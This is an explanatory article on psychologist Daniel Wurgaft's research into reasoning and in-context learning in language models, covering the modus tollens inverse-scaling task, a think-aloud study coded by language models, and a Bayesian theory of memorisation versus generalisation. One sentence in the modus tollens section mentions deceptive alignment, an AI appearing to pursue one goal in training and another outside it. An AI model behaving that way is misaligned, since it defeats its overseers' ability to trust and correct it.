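# Daniel Wurgaft: career and research on reasoning and learning in language models

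## Education, career and collaborators

Daniel Wurgaft is a PhD student in cognitive psychology at Stanford University who studies how people and language models reason and learn. Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue the text a user gives them, and they underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In much of his research, Wurgaft uses methods from the study of the human mind to investigate why these models come to reason and learn as they do. In the abstract of his 15 May 2026 talk, *A Rational Analysis of Few-Shot Learning in Transformers*, Wurgaft (2026) proposed treating transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, as "animal models of few-shot learning". Few-shot learning is the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples. Biologists study mice partly because they can control a mouse's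 whole life. Similarly, researchers can choose every example a small transformer is given, which they can't do with a child.

### From Toronto to Stanford

Wurgaft studied computer science and psychology at the University of Toronto. One of Wurgaft's early papers is *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), which reports the results of a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. Its appendix lists Wurgaft's affiliation as the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. By May 2025 Wurgaft had moved to Stanford's psychology department, the affiliation on the title page of *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025). Wurgaft therefore probably began the PhD between those two papers. The department's *Department Area* page lists Wurgaft under Cognitive, one of five areas.

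Wurgaft works at Stanford with Noah Goodman, who holds posts in psychology and computer science and leads the Computation and Cognition Lab (CoCoLab). Goodman co-authored four of the seven papers in the table below.

A 2025 profile also describes Wurgaft as a research fellow at Goodfire, a San Francisco company that does interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained neural networks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) lists both Goodfire and Stanford psychology as Wurgaft's affiliations. Goodfire (2025) advertised a fellowship that autumn in which fellows would work full-time with a senior researcher in its San Francisco office for three months, and exceptional fellows might move to a full-time research post. Wurgaft probably belonged to that group, but the announcement doesn't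 name the fellows. Wurgaft was still publishing with Goodfire's researchers in May 2026, well after a three-month autumn term would have ended, though papers often come out months after the work is done.

### Collaborators and papers

Wurgaft entered the 2023 contest with Sicong Huang, who was then also at Toronto and the Vector Institute. They wrote a task that tests whether a model recognises modus tollens, a valid form of argument. The organisers received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded prizes to 11, including this task. All 11 were third prizes, worth $5,000 each, because no entry met the standard for a higher prize.

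The think-aloud study came from Goodman's group at Stanford, and Wurgaft shares first authorship with Ben Prystawski, another psychology student. They asked 640 people to talk through arithmetic puzzles, then used language models to turn the recordings into data about the steps in each person's reasoning. Their co-authors were Goodman and Kanishk Gandhi at Stanford, and Cedegao Zhang and Joshua Tenenbaum at MIT.

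Wurgaft's most frequent co-author is Ekdeep Singh Lubana, who co-wrote every paper in the table from June 2025 onward. The first of these, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), sets out a mathematical theory of when a model memorises the tasks in its training data and when it learns to handle new ones. Lubana was then in a Harvard program on the "physics of intelligence" and later moved to Goodfire. Goodfire's fellowship announcement lists Lubana as the contact for work on the dynamics of representations and gives this paper as an example.

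Two physicists, Hidenori Tanaka and Gautam Reddy, joined that project. Tanaka belonged to the same Harvard program. Reddy runs a laboratory in Princeton's physics department and had already studied, with Alex Nguyen, how networks pass from memorising to generalising on a small classification problem. The joint paper takes one of its three test settings from that work. Its acknowledgements also thank Prystawski and, in the Harvard group, Eric Bigelow. Bigelow and Wurgaft then shared first authorship of the *Belief Dynamics* paper, whose co-authors include Goodman, Tanaka and Lubana. It compares two ways of changing a model's behaviour: putting examples in its prompt, and altering its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs.

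The 2026 papers include more coauthors from Goodfire. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) and *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) are both about the geometry of model activations. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) is about what a large model can learn that a small one cannot. Huang here is Jing Huang, not Sicong Huang.

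| Date | Paper | Wurgaft's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Inverse Scaling* | Among the authors of the winning tasks |
| May 2025 | *Scaling up the think-aloud method* | Shared first, with Ben Prystawski |
| June 2025 | *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* | Shared first, with Ekdeep Singh Lubana |
| November 2025 | *Belief Dynamics* | Shared first, with Eric Bigelow |
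| February 2026 | *The Shape of Beliefs* | Third |
| May 2026 | *Why Larger Models Learn More* | Second |
| May 2026 | *Manifold Steering* | Shared first, with Can Rager and Matthew Kowal |

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (June 2025) appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The reference list of *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) lists *Manifold Steering* as a paper at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. A bibliography page titled *Daniel Wurgaft* also lists two papers from autumn 2025: *Priors in Time*, on interpretability, and a study of how models that take both images and text understand data visualizations.

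### Ideas the papers rely on

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training runs the model over an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet, and compares each prediction with the token that follows. The penalty for a poor prediction, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. The loss is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, to lower the loss. At this stage nobody gives the model rules of grammar or logic. It learns whatever helps it predict, including the mistakes people make in writing.

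"Scale" covers the number of weights, the amount of training text and the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. By a "larger" model McKenzie and colleagues mean one with more training compute, whether that comes from more weights or from more text; the models in their contest ran from roughly 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Loss falls with scale in a regular way, which Huang and colleagues write as

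L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, L₀ is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become, and A and B are constants. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, α is about 0.46, so doubling the number of weights shrinks the middle term by about 27 percent.

The formula describes average loss over all the training text, but a model's skill at a particular task can change differently. Huang and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text with invented tasks mixed in at controlled frequencies, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were infrequent and complex. They attribute this to competition for neurons. A small model uses its neurons for common or simple tasks, and further training on those tasks overwrites whatever it had begun to learn of a rare one. A large model gets good enough at the common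 tasks that training on them no longer changes its weights much, so it retains what it learned from a rare example until it sees the next one.

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but the model can still adapt to the text in its prompt. For example, given "apple: blip, carrot: zog, pear: blip, onion:", a capable model continues with "zog". It has inferred from three examples that "blip" goes with fruit and "zog" with vegetables, but it won't retain this rule in a new conversation. Researchers call this in-context learning. Many use the term only for cases like this one, where the prompt contains worked examples of a task. Wurgaft and colleagues use it more broadly, for any way in which a model uses its context to adapt its predictions and reduce its loss, including following an instruction.

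Knowledge from training can also interfere with a model's ability to follow its prompt. In one winning entry in the 2023 contest, Xudong Shen told models to redefine π as 462 and then asked for its first digit. McKenzie and colleagues found that in every model family they tested, the largest model did worse on such questions than the smallest. They attributed this to larger models relying more on what they learned in training.

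Bayesian probability specifies how much weight a learner should give to old expectations and how much to new evidence. Suppose 80 percent of the balls in urn A are red, and 40 percent of those in urn B. Someone picks an urn out of sight, and you know they pick A one time in five. Your prior probability for A, before any evidence, is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. They then draw a red ball. Red is twice as likely from A as from B, so the odds double to 1 to 2, and your posterior probability for A, after the evidence, is one third. If each ball goes back before the next draw, a second red ball makes the odds even, and four reds in a row raise the probability to 0.8. If the first ball had been another colour, which is three times as likely from B, the probability of A would have dropped to about 0.08.

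To predict whether the next ball will be red, you average the chance of red in each urn, weighted by that urn's posterior probability. After two reds that gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or a 60 percent chance of another red. You don't have to decide which urn it is. Wurgaft and colleagues build their theory of in-context learning on averages of this kind.

Logarithms simplify the arithmetic by turning multiplication of odds into addition. The log of the posterior odds equals the log of the prior odds plus a contribution from each observation, so a long enough run of evidence can overcome a strong prior against an idea. The probability follows an S-shaped curve. In an unbroken run of reds, it rises slowly from 0.2, climbs fastest around even odds, and flattens out near 1. Bigelow and colleagues use this form to predict how many examples in a prompt are needed to switch a model from one behaviour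 to another.

Rational analysis is the argument for describing a neural network or a person as if it calculated probabilities. The psychologist John Anderson set it out in *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, first published in 1990. The analyst states what the learner is trying to achieve, describes its environment, and assumes as little as possible about the limits on its computing power. From these the analyst derives the best possible behaviour and compares it with what the learner does. If the two disagree, the analyst revises the assumptions and tries again. Anderson applied the method to memory, and argued that people forget things at roughly the rate at which those things stop being useful. This kind of explanation does not depend on how the learner works, so it can hold even if a mind or a network reaches the best answer by a route that looks nothing like a probability calculation.

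Goodman had worked in this tradition long before Wurgaft came to Stanford. A 2008 paper by Goodman, Tenenbaum, Jacob Feldman and Thomas Griffiths gave a rational analysis of how people learn rule-based concepts. In 2015 Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Goodman focused on the limits on thinking and asked how best to use scarce time and computation. Wurgaft and Lubana's paper cites both works and applies the approach to neural networks, with two limits of its own: networks tend towards simple solutions, and they learn less from each additional batch of data than an ideal learner would.

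A standard criticism of rational analysis is that an analyst with enough freedom to choose the goal, the prior and the limits can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The criticism is reasonable, and the best protection against it is to leave very few choices open and then predict results that weren't used in the fitting. Wurgaft and colleagues fit three parameters to a transformer's predictions under some training conditions, then test the theory on conditions they had held back.

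## Tests of reasoning in language models and in people

Two early papers by Wurgaft and co-authors use problems with definite right answers. One paper studies the answers language models gave, and the other studies what people said as they tried to solve problems.

### Modus tollens in the Inverse Scaling Prize

The organisers of the 2022 Inverse Scaling Prize looked for tasks that language models do worse on as they get larger, because training for prediction leads them to do something other than what their users want. Each entrant submitted at least 300 test questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and plots of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes did on it. McKenzie and colleagues also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case entrants had picked questions that GPT-3 happened to get wrong. They had contractors check the answer keys of the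 winning tasks, because marking right answers as wrong can also produce inverse scaling.

Huang and Wurgaft won their prize in the second round with 1,236 questions of a single form. In the published example, the model reads that if John has a pet then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. It then has to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct to conclude that John has no pet. The right answer is "Yes", because if John had a pet, he would have a dog. A model's answer was whichever of the two words it gave the higher probability. The contractors agreed with the answer key on 98.8 percent of the questions they checked.

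In every series of models tested for the prize, accuracy dropped sharply as the models got larger, from close to 100 percent to close to 0.

McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to imitation. The psychologist Peter Wason reported in 1968 that people often misapply modus tollens, so the text models train on probably contains many examples of the mistake. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in text, including mistaken ones.

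According to the paper, this would matter because people will increasingly involve models in decisions, and a model that gets modus tollens wrong reaches the opposite of the valid conclusion. People would also find the error especially hard to notice, because they are prone to it themselves. This is the clearest statement about the risks of AI published under Wurgaft's name. The paper also discusses deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to pursue one goal in training and pursues another outside it. But Wurgaft is one of 27 authors and contributed a task, so that passage is weak evidence of Wurgaft's own views.

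### A test on which the answer is always "Yes"

The correct answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes", so a tiny change in a model's general preference for one word can move its score from 0 to 100 percent without any change in its grasp of logic. For example, a model that ignores the question and always gives "Yes" a probability of 51 percent and "No" 49 percent scores 100 percent. With those probabilities swapped, it scores 0.

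A balanced test would add an equal number of invalid arguments, to which the right answer is "No". A natural choice is affirming the consequent, as in "If John has a pet then John has a dog; John has a dog; therefore John has a pet." People often accept this argument, but it is invalid because John's dog might not be a pet; it could be a working dog, for example. The table shows the percentage score for different ways of answering.

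| Way of answering | Original questions | Added invalid questions | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Yes" | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always "No" | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| At random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct logic | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Both human fallacies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original questions can't distinguish between the two main explanations, that a model has learned human fallacies or that it just answers "No". On the balanced test, these explanations predict scores 50 points apart.

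McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance probably explains why accuracy is nearly always 100 or 0 percent, since any leaning towards one answer affects every question alike. Their other results also point to such a leaning. When they tested an Anthropic model at 15 points during its training, accuracy on the task flipped several times at every model size, which is hard to explain if the model was slowly learning a human mistake. Under the imitation account, small models should also have answered at random and scored about 50 percent. If the contractors got nearly all of these questions right, it's less clear that the models had a common human error to copy, though the contractors could take their time and look things up.

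Still, the shift went from "Yes" to "No" in one series after another, so it probably wasn't chance. Something about these models changed with scale, but the questions can't show that it was their logical reasoning.

Later work supports this caution. *Position* (2025) reports a test of base models, which are trained only to predict text. Most of the contest's models were also of this kind. Each of the test's 7,600 pairs of prompts contains a valid argument and a nearly identical invalid one, and the models completed the invalid arguments with the stated conclusion as readily as the valid ones. Researchers now also build tests that include the missing invalid arguments. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that mixes modus tollens and modus ponens ("if p then q; p; therefore q") with the two standard invalid forms.

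### Recovery in larger models

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, including modus tollens, performance fell as the models got larger, then rose again, a pattern the researchers call U-shaped scaling. The table gives the PaLM models' accuracy on modus tollens, in percent, by number of weights.

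| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| With a worked example, different each time | 100.0 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 50.5 |
| With one fixed worked example | 100.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 78.4 |
| With the same example and its reasoning steps | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.99 |

The recovery was partial, as the largest model still scored below the smallest. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models had become good enough to perform an easier "distractor" task, and that the largest models could ignore it. Here, the distractor task would be giving the most likely answer, including common human errors. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

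A worked example alone did surprisingly little. The examples in the second row came from Huang and Wurgaft's own questions, so they all ended in "Yes", yet the 62-billion model said "Yes" far less often than before. In the contest, though, worked examples had improved the trend on this task. Reasoning steps made a much bigger difference. The last two rows use the same example, and spelling out its reasoning raised the 8-billion model from 0 to 99.4 percent. The questions can't distinguish whether the model could reason correctly once it wrote the steps down or whether the steps just made it answer "Yes" again.

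OpenAI's GPT-4 scored close to 100 percent in 2023, with and without extra training on human feedback, so the original result no longer held. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave the questions to three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. All three stayed above 98 percent however long they reasoned.

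### When longer reasoning hurts

Ethan Perez, one of the contest's organisers, is also an author of that 2025 paper, which looks for inverse scaling as a model reasons for longer instead of as its training is scaled up. The contest's old tasks mostly didn't show this effect, so Gema and colleagues wrote new ones. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as it reasoned for longer. With five distracting statements, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 model fell from 70 percent on its shortest answers to 30 percent on its longest.

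A model may write more on problems it is likely to get wrong, so longer reasoning could be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. This could explain the R1 drop, which appeared only when the model chose its own length. Opus 4 also got worse when the researchers asked it for more reasoning, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the decline.

Others have since confirmed the general pattern. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then declines. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) links long reasoning to models abandoning correct answers they had already reached. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause by cutting off a single chain of reasoning at successive points and measuring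 the accuracy of the answer at each. Because the comparison is within one attempt, differences between long and short attempts can't explain the result. Much of the surplus reasoning only wastes time, and *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates this "verbose" kind from the harmful kind that turns right answers into wrong ones.

### Do better models make more human mistakes?

Huang and Wurgaft were concerned that models would come to share human fallacies as they grew. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea, using a psychological theory that predicts which fallacies people commit. According to the theory, people drop an alternative too early when new information appears to favour another. For example, suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen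 and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. Does Mary have an ace? About 60 percent of people say yes, because the king seems to match the first possibility, but Sally could also have a king if the second is true.

Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems on which the theory predicts that people will commit a fallacy, and gave them to 38 models. More capable models, as ranked by users' votes on a public leaderboard, got no more of the problems right, but a larger share of their errors were the ones the theory predicts. The correlation was modest, at 0.36, and all the problems were chosen to provoke fallacies, so the results are weak evidence of how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. They do support a narrower version of the 2022 concern, that as models become more capable, their remaining mistakes increasingly resemble people's.

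*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that 142 people and 46 models showed similar patterns of error on questions about causes, and that accuracy in both groups shifted with seemingly arbitrary changes in wording.

The newest evidence on conditionals themselves points the other way. If someone says "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50", most people infer that they won't get the money if they don't mow the lawn. That inference is a logical fallacy, because the speaker might pay for some other reason, but it is a sensible reading of what the speaker meant. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages on sentences of this kind. People consistently inferred the implied meaning. Some models followed the logical definition perfectly and missed what was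 implied, while others stuck to one interpretation for every sentence. Because the scoring counts a strictly logical answer as wrong, these models' errors show a mismatch with people more than a failure to reason. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

### Why psychologists stopped asking people to think aloud

A "Yes" or "No" answer gives very little information about how anyone reached it, as the modus tollens results show. Psychologists have long addressed this problem by asking people to say whatever comes to mind as they work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used this think-aloud method to study chess players and drew on it for their General Problem Solver, an early computer model of thought.

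The method was laborious because researchers had to transcribe each recording and classify every step by hand, so classic studies often had only one or a few participants. Most cognitive scientists abandoned it as psychology moved to large samples. Newell and Donald Waterman had proposed automating the analysis in 1971, but the AI of the time couldn't do it. The method survived in fields such as education, where small studies are still suitable. For *Learning Critical Testing Literacy Through Puzzles* (2026), two pairs of students talked through two puzzles for 20 to 30 minutes, and the researchers looked for themes in the recordings themselves.

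In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft and colleagues used language models to code participants' verbal reports. They believe the study is the largest think-aloud experiment ever run.

### From speech to graphs

The task was the Game of 24, in which a player gets four numbers between 1 and 13 and has to make 24 from them by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Besides the 640 people who thought aloud, the researchers recruited a comparison group of 60 who were not asked to. Each person had ten problems, ranging from easy to hard, and three minutes for each. Every 20 seconds, software checked whether people in the think-aloud group were talking and prompted them if they had gone quiet.

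OpenAI's Whisper program transcribed the recordings, and a language model discarded those that contained nothing about the game, which removed 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts. After some smaller exclusions, 4,947 attempts by 541 people remained. Another language model then turned each transcript into a short computer program that draws the person's search as a graph. Each point is the set of numbers still available, and each arrow is an operation the person considered.

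Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 9. A player tries three times four, which is twelve, and doubles it to get 24, but then notices the unused nine. The player starts again with nine plus three, remarks that twelve and a two would do it, and gets the two by dividing four by two. The graph looks like this:

```
{2,3,4,9} --3×4--> {2,9,12} --2×12--> {9,24}   abandoned
{2,3,4,9} --9+3--> {2,4,12} --4÷2--> {2,12} --2×12--> {24}
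{24} --subgoal--> {2,12}
```

The last arrow runs backwards from the target, because the player worked out what would be needed before knowing how to get it. Software checked each graph for bad arithmetic and for numbers the player didn't have, and sent faulty graphs back to the language model for up to five rounds of correction.

To test the coding, two authors coded 50 attempts by hand. They measured the distance between two graphs by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other, then dividing by the larger number of points plus the larger number of arrows. The graph above has six points and six arrows. A coder who missed the abandoned attempt would leave out two of each, giving a distance of 4/12, or 0.33.

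The researchers tested seven language models, all of which agreed with the human coders less than the two humans agreed with each other. The best came fairly close, and the researchers call the agreement moderate. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the fewest errors. It coded the whole collection in under two hours for $74, whereas they estimate that a person would need 816 hours. These savings justify the lower accuracy when averaging over thousands of attempts, but any single graph is less reliable.

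### What people did

People's searches shared the same short sequences of operations, especially those of two or three steps, far more often than they would if players chose legal moves at random. The authors take this as a sign of shared strategies that span several steps. Random play is a weak baseline, though, and a common preference for addition over division would by itself produce some of this overlap.

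Division was the clearest obstacle. People solved 20 percent of the problems that require it and 59 percent of the rest. Of those who failed a problem that required division, 47 percent never tried dividing. The authors conclude that people fail largely because they don't think of the right kind of move. That fits the people who never tried division, but the other 53 percent tried it and still failed.

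People rarely worked backwards. Only 9 percent of attempts included a subgoal, and 58 percent of people never set one. Most subgoals were pairs of numbers that multiply to 24, like the 2 and 12 above. People succeeded in 65 percent of attempts with one subgoal and 53 percent of those with none, but attempts with two or more showed no advantage. This is a correlation, and setting a subgoal may just be easier on a problem already going well. The pattern was also weaker or not significant when the researchers used either of the two next-best models to code the speech, so this is the least secure of the findings.

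### How far to trust what people say

An old objection to the think-aloud method is that talking changes how people think. People who thought aloud took about seven seconds longer per problem than the comparison group and solved 49 percent of the problems, while the comparison group solved 53 percent of the same problems. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but with only 60 people in the comparison group, a small real effect would be easy to miss. Thinking aloud didn't seem to change which problems people found hard, so it more likely slowed them down than changed their approach.

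A harder problem is that people don't say everything they consider, so some of those who "never tried" division may have tried it silently. The graphs also omit some of what people do say. A remark such as "there has to be some multiplication here" can guide a whole search, but the graphs leave it out because it isn't an operation on particular numbers.

### Use in 2026

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, cite the study among the work that renewed interest in the method, and ask whether speech reveals anything that choices don't. Their data came from 72 people who thought aloud while choosing between gambles. For each person, a language model wrote small programs to predict the choices, sometimes from earlier choices alone and sometimes from the speech as well. With speech, the best program fitted new choices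 better for about 60 percent of people, a significant improvement on average. For 69 percent, it also belonged to a different family of explanations. For example, it might evaluate each gamble as a whole, while the best program without speech compared the two directly. They conclude that speech reveals mechanisms that can't be found from choices alone. They don't report how often the family changes when the search is rerun on the same data, so some of that 69 percent may be noise.

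In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) worked only from the wrong answers that people and reasoning models gave on visual puzzles. They had a language model search for short programs that reproduce these mistakes, and the programs could account for about half of them. Both people and models tended to settle on rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. The programs describe the rule someone ended up with but not how they arrived at it, which LeGris and colleagues suggest studying with think-aloud recordings.

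## A rational theory of in-context learning, tested on small models

Small transformers trained on a fixed list of tasks don't always memorize the list. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. The models saw pairs of inputs and outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. The rule connecting inputs to outputs always came from a fixed list. With up to about 64 rules on the list, the models identified which rule applied but did badly on unlisted rules. With tens of thousands, they handled new rules almost as well as possible, even though memorizing the list would have given them a lower training loss.

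In 2023 Aaditya Singh and others reported that a transformer can learn to classify new items from examples in its prompt, then lose that ability as training continues and rely on memorized labels instead. This pattern is called transient generalization. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* tries to explain why a network learns a general strategy that fits its training data worse than memorization does, and why the network later loses that strategy.

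### Three settings and two ideal predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers in three settings. In "balls and urns", each urn holds its own mixture of 8, 12 or 16 types of ball. Each training sequence is a series of draws from one urn, with replacement, and the network predicts each next ball. The linear regression setting follows Raventós and colleagues. In the classification setting, the network receives a series of items, each with one of two labels, and then labels a noisy copy of one of them.

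In each setting, the researchers drew D tasks at random from a broad distribution and trained the network only on those. A task is an urn, a regression rule, or an item with its label. D, the task diversity, ranged from 4 to 4,096.

They compared the networks with two ideal Bayesian predictors. In the urn setting, the memorizing predictor assumes that the current urn is one of the D urns from training. It updates the probability of each urn and averages over them, as in the earlier example with urns A and B. The generalizing predictor assumes that the urn could hold any mixture, with all mixtures equally likely at the start. To make the best prediction under that assumption, it adds one to the number of times each type has come up and divides each result by the new total.

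Suppose the only training urns are A, with 80 percent red balls, and B, with 40 percent, and the rest of the balls are blue. A new urn is 10 percent red, and two of the first 20 balls drawn from it are red. The generalizing predictor gives a 3 in 22 chance, or about 14 percent, that the next ball is red. The memorizing predictor settles on urn B's 40 percent and can never go lower, however many blue balls appear. On the two training urns, though, it does better than the generalizing predictor, because it only has to tell them apart.

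Real networks trained on few tasks soon matched the memorizing predictor, while those trained on many still matched the generalizing one after 100,000 training steps. With intermediate numbers of tasks, such as 256 urns or 64 regression rules, they first approached the generalizing predictor and then moved towards the memorizing one.

### Evidence against complexity

The theory describes a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors:

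prediction = p × M + (1 − p) × G

M and G are the predictions of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, and p is the posterior probability of the memorizing one, given the training data. The theory is therefore Bayesian at two levels. Within a prompt, each predictor weighs up the possible urns, and over the course of training, evidence accumulates for one predictor or the other. The log-odds of the memorizing predictor are

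η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β

and p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)). The symbols mean the following:

- N is the number of training steps.
- ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's.
- α sets how quickly the returns from further training diminish.
- γ converts the difference in loss into evidence.
- ΔK^β is shorthand for ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors in bits.
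- β sets how heavily complexity counts.

An ideal Bayesian learner's evidence would grow in proportion to N, but a neural network gains less from each successive batch. The reducible part of its loss typically falls as a power law, A/n^α at step n, so the total over N steps grows as N^(1−α). When α is 0.5, 100 times as much training gives 10 times as much evidence. This step of the derivation is loose because it divides by a predictor's own loss to get γ, then uses the same γ for both predictors. The main support for the formula is therefore how well it fits.

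The complexity term comes from a prior that favours simple solutions. The prior probability of a predictor is proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that implements it. No one can compute K exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and any data it needs with four standard compression programs and taking the smallest result. The memorizing predictor's complexity grows with task diversity because it needs a table of every training urn, while the generalizing predictor needs only the counting rule.

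As an example with invented numbers, let α = 0.5, γ = 1 and ΔL = 0.1, so the evidence term is 0.1 × √N. The table shows how much weight the memorizing predictor gets when the complexity term is 10 and when more tasks raise it to 20.

| Training steps | Evidence term | Weight at complexity 10 | Weight at complexity 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50% | under 0.1% |
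| 22,500 | 15 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 40,000 | 20 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 62,500 | 25 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Early in training there is little evidence, so the prior dominates and the simpler, generalizing predictor gets nearly all the weight. The memorizing predictor has the lower loss, however, so evidence for it keeps building up and eventually outweighs its complexity. That is the theory's explanation of transient generalization. The crossover comes at

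N* = [ΔK^β / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

which is 10,000 steps in one case and 40,000 in the other. Doubling the complexity term made the general strategy last four times as long.

More tasks also reduce ΔL, because a long enough list of urns covers the possible mixtures so well that the two predictors nearly agree. If ΔL fell to 0.05 while the complexity term rose to 20, the crossover would move to 160,000 steps. A researcher who stopped at 100,000 would wrongly conclude that the network had permanently learned to generalize. As ΔL approaches zero, the crossover time goes to infinity, and the network would keep its general strategy however long it trained.

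### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the networks' predictions without looking at their internal weights. Each fit covered a map of 11 training runs, each with a different task diversity and many checkpoints. They made 72 maps, varying the setting, the length of the prompt, the number of dimensions or ball types, and the width of the network. The mean R² was 0.97 in regression, the mean agreement with the networks' answers was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for urns. An earlier method by Core Francisco Park, Lubana and others fitted the mixing weights separately for every combination of training time and task diversity, which would have required over 900 parameters for many of these maps.

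Without α, the formula predicted a switch to memorizing that was much too fast, and without β, it penalized complexity far too harshly.

The held-out conditions are a fairly easy test. The researchers fitted each map on 80 percent of its conditions and tested on the other 20 percent, so the formula mostly had to interpolate between conditions it had been fitted to. For a harder test, they trained networks on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million to check the prediction that crossover time grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. It did, but these two networks took longer to switch than the formula predicted.

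These long runs also used a learning rate that shrank over time. With a constant learning rate, many networks stopped partway between the two predictors, although the formula predicts that they should eventually reach the memorizing one. A shrinking rate helped, but not reliably. In regression, it worked when the learning rate rose over the first 500 steps of training and failed when it rose over the first 5,000. The authors acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain this.

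The complexity estimate is another weak point. In three classification maps, the compressed code for the two predictors was about the same size when there were few items, yet the networks clearly memorized. This is probably because a transformer can store a few items more easily than it can copy the right label from the prompt, a difference that the length of a Python program doesn't capture. The authors multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in these maps, after which the formula fitted well. They disclose this correction, but they made it after seeing the data. They call the link between program length and difficulty for a transformer a crucial limitation.

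The theory also does not cover the very start of training, when a network matches neither predictor. With N near zero, the formula would predict that an untrained network generalizes almost perfectly, so the authors apply it only once some mixture of the two predictors describes the network well. They modelled behaviour only on the training tasks and chose settings where two predictors are enough, although Park and colleagues had found four strategies in networks trained on Markov chains, sequences in which each token depends on the one before. All the networks were tiny, with 64 numbers representing each token and one attention head per layer.

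### Wider networks and rare tasks

When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, the networks kept memorizing at higher task diversities. The fitted β fell exponentially with width, which they interpreted as a sign that larger models penalize complexity less. Because β comes from the fit, its decline describes the effect but doesn't identify the cause. Raventós and colleagues had similarly found that deeper or wider networks needed more tasks before they generalized. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, had the opposite effect.

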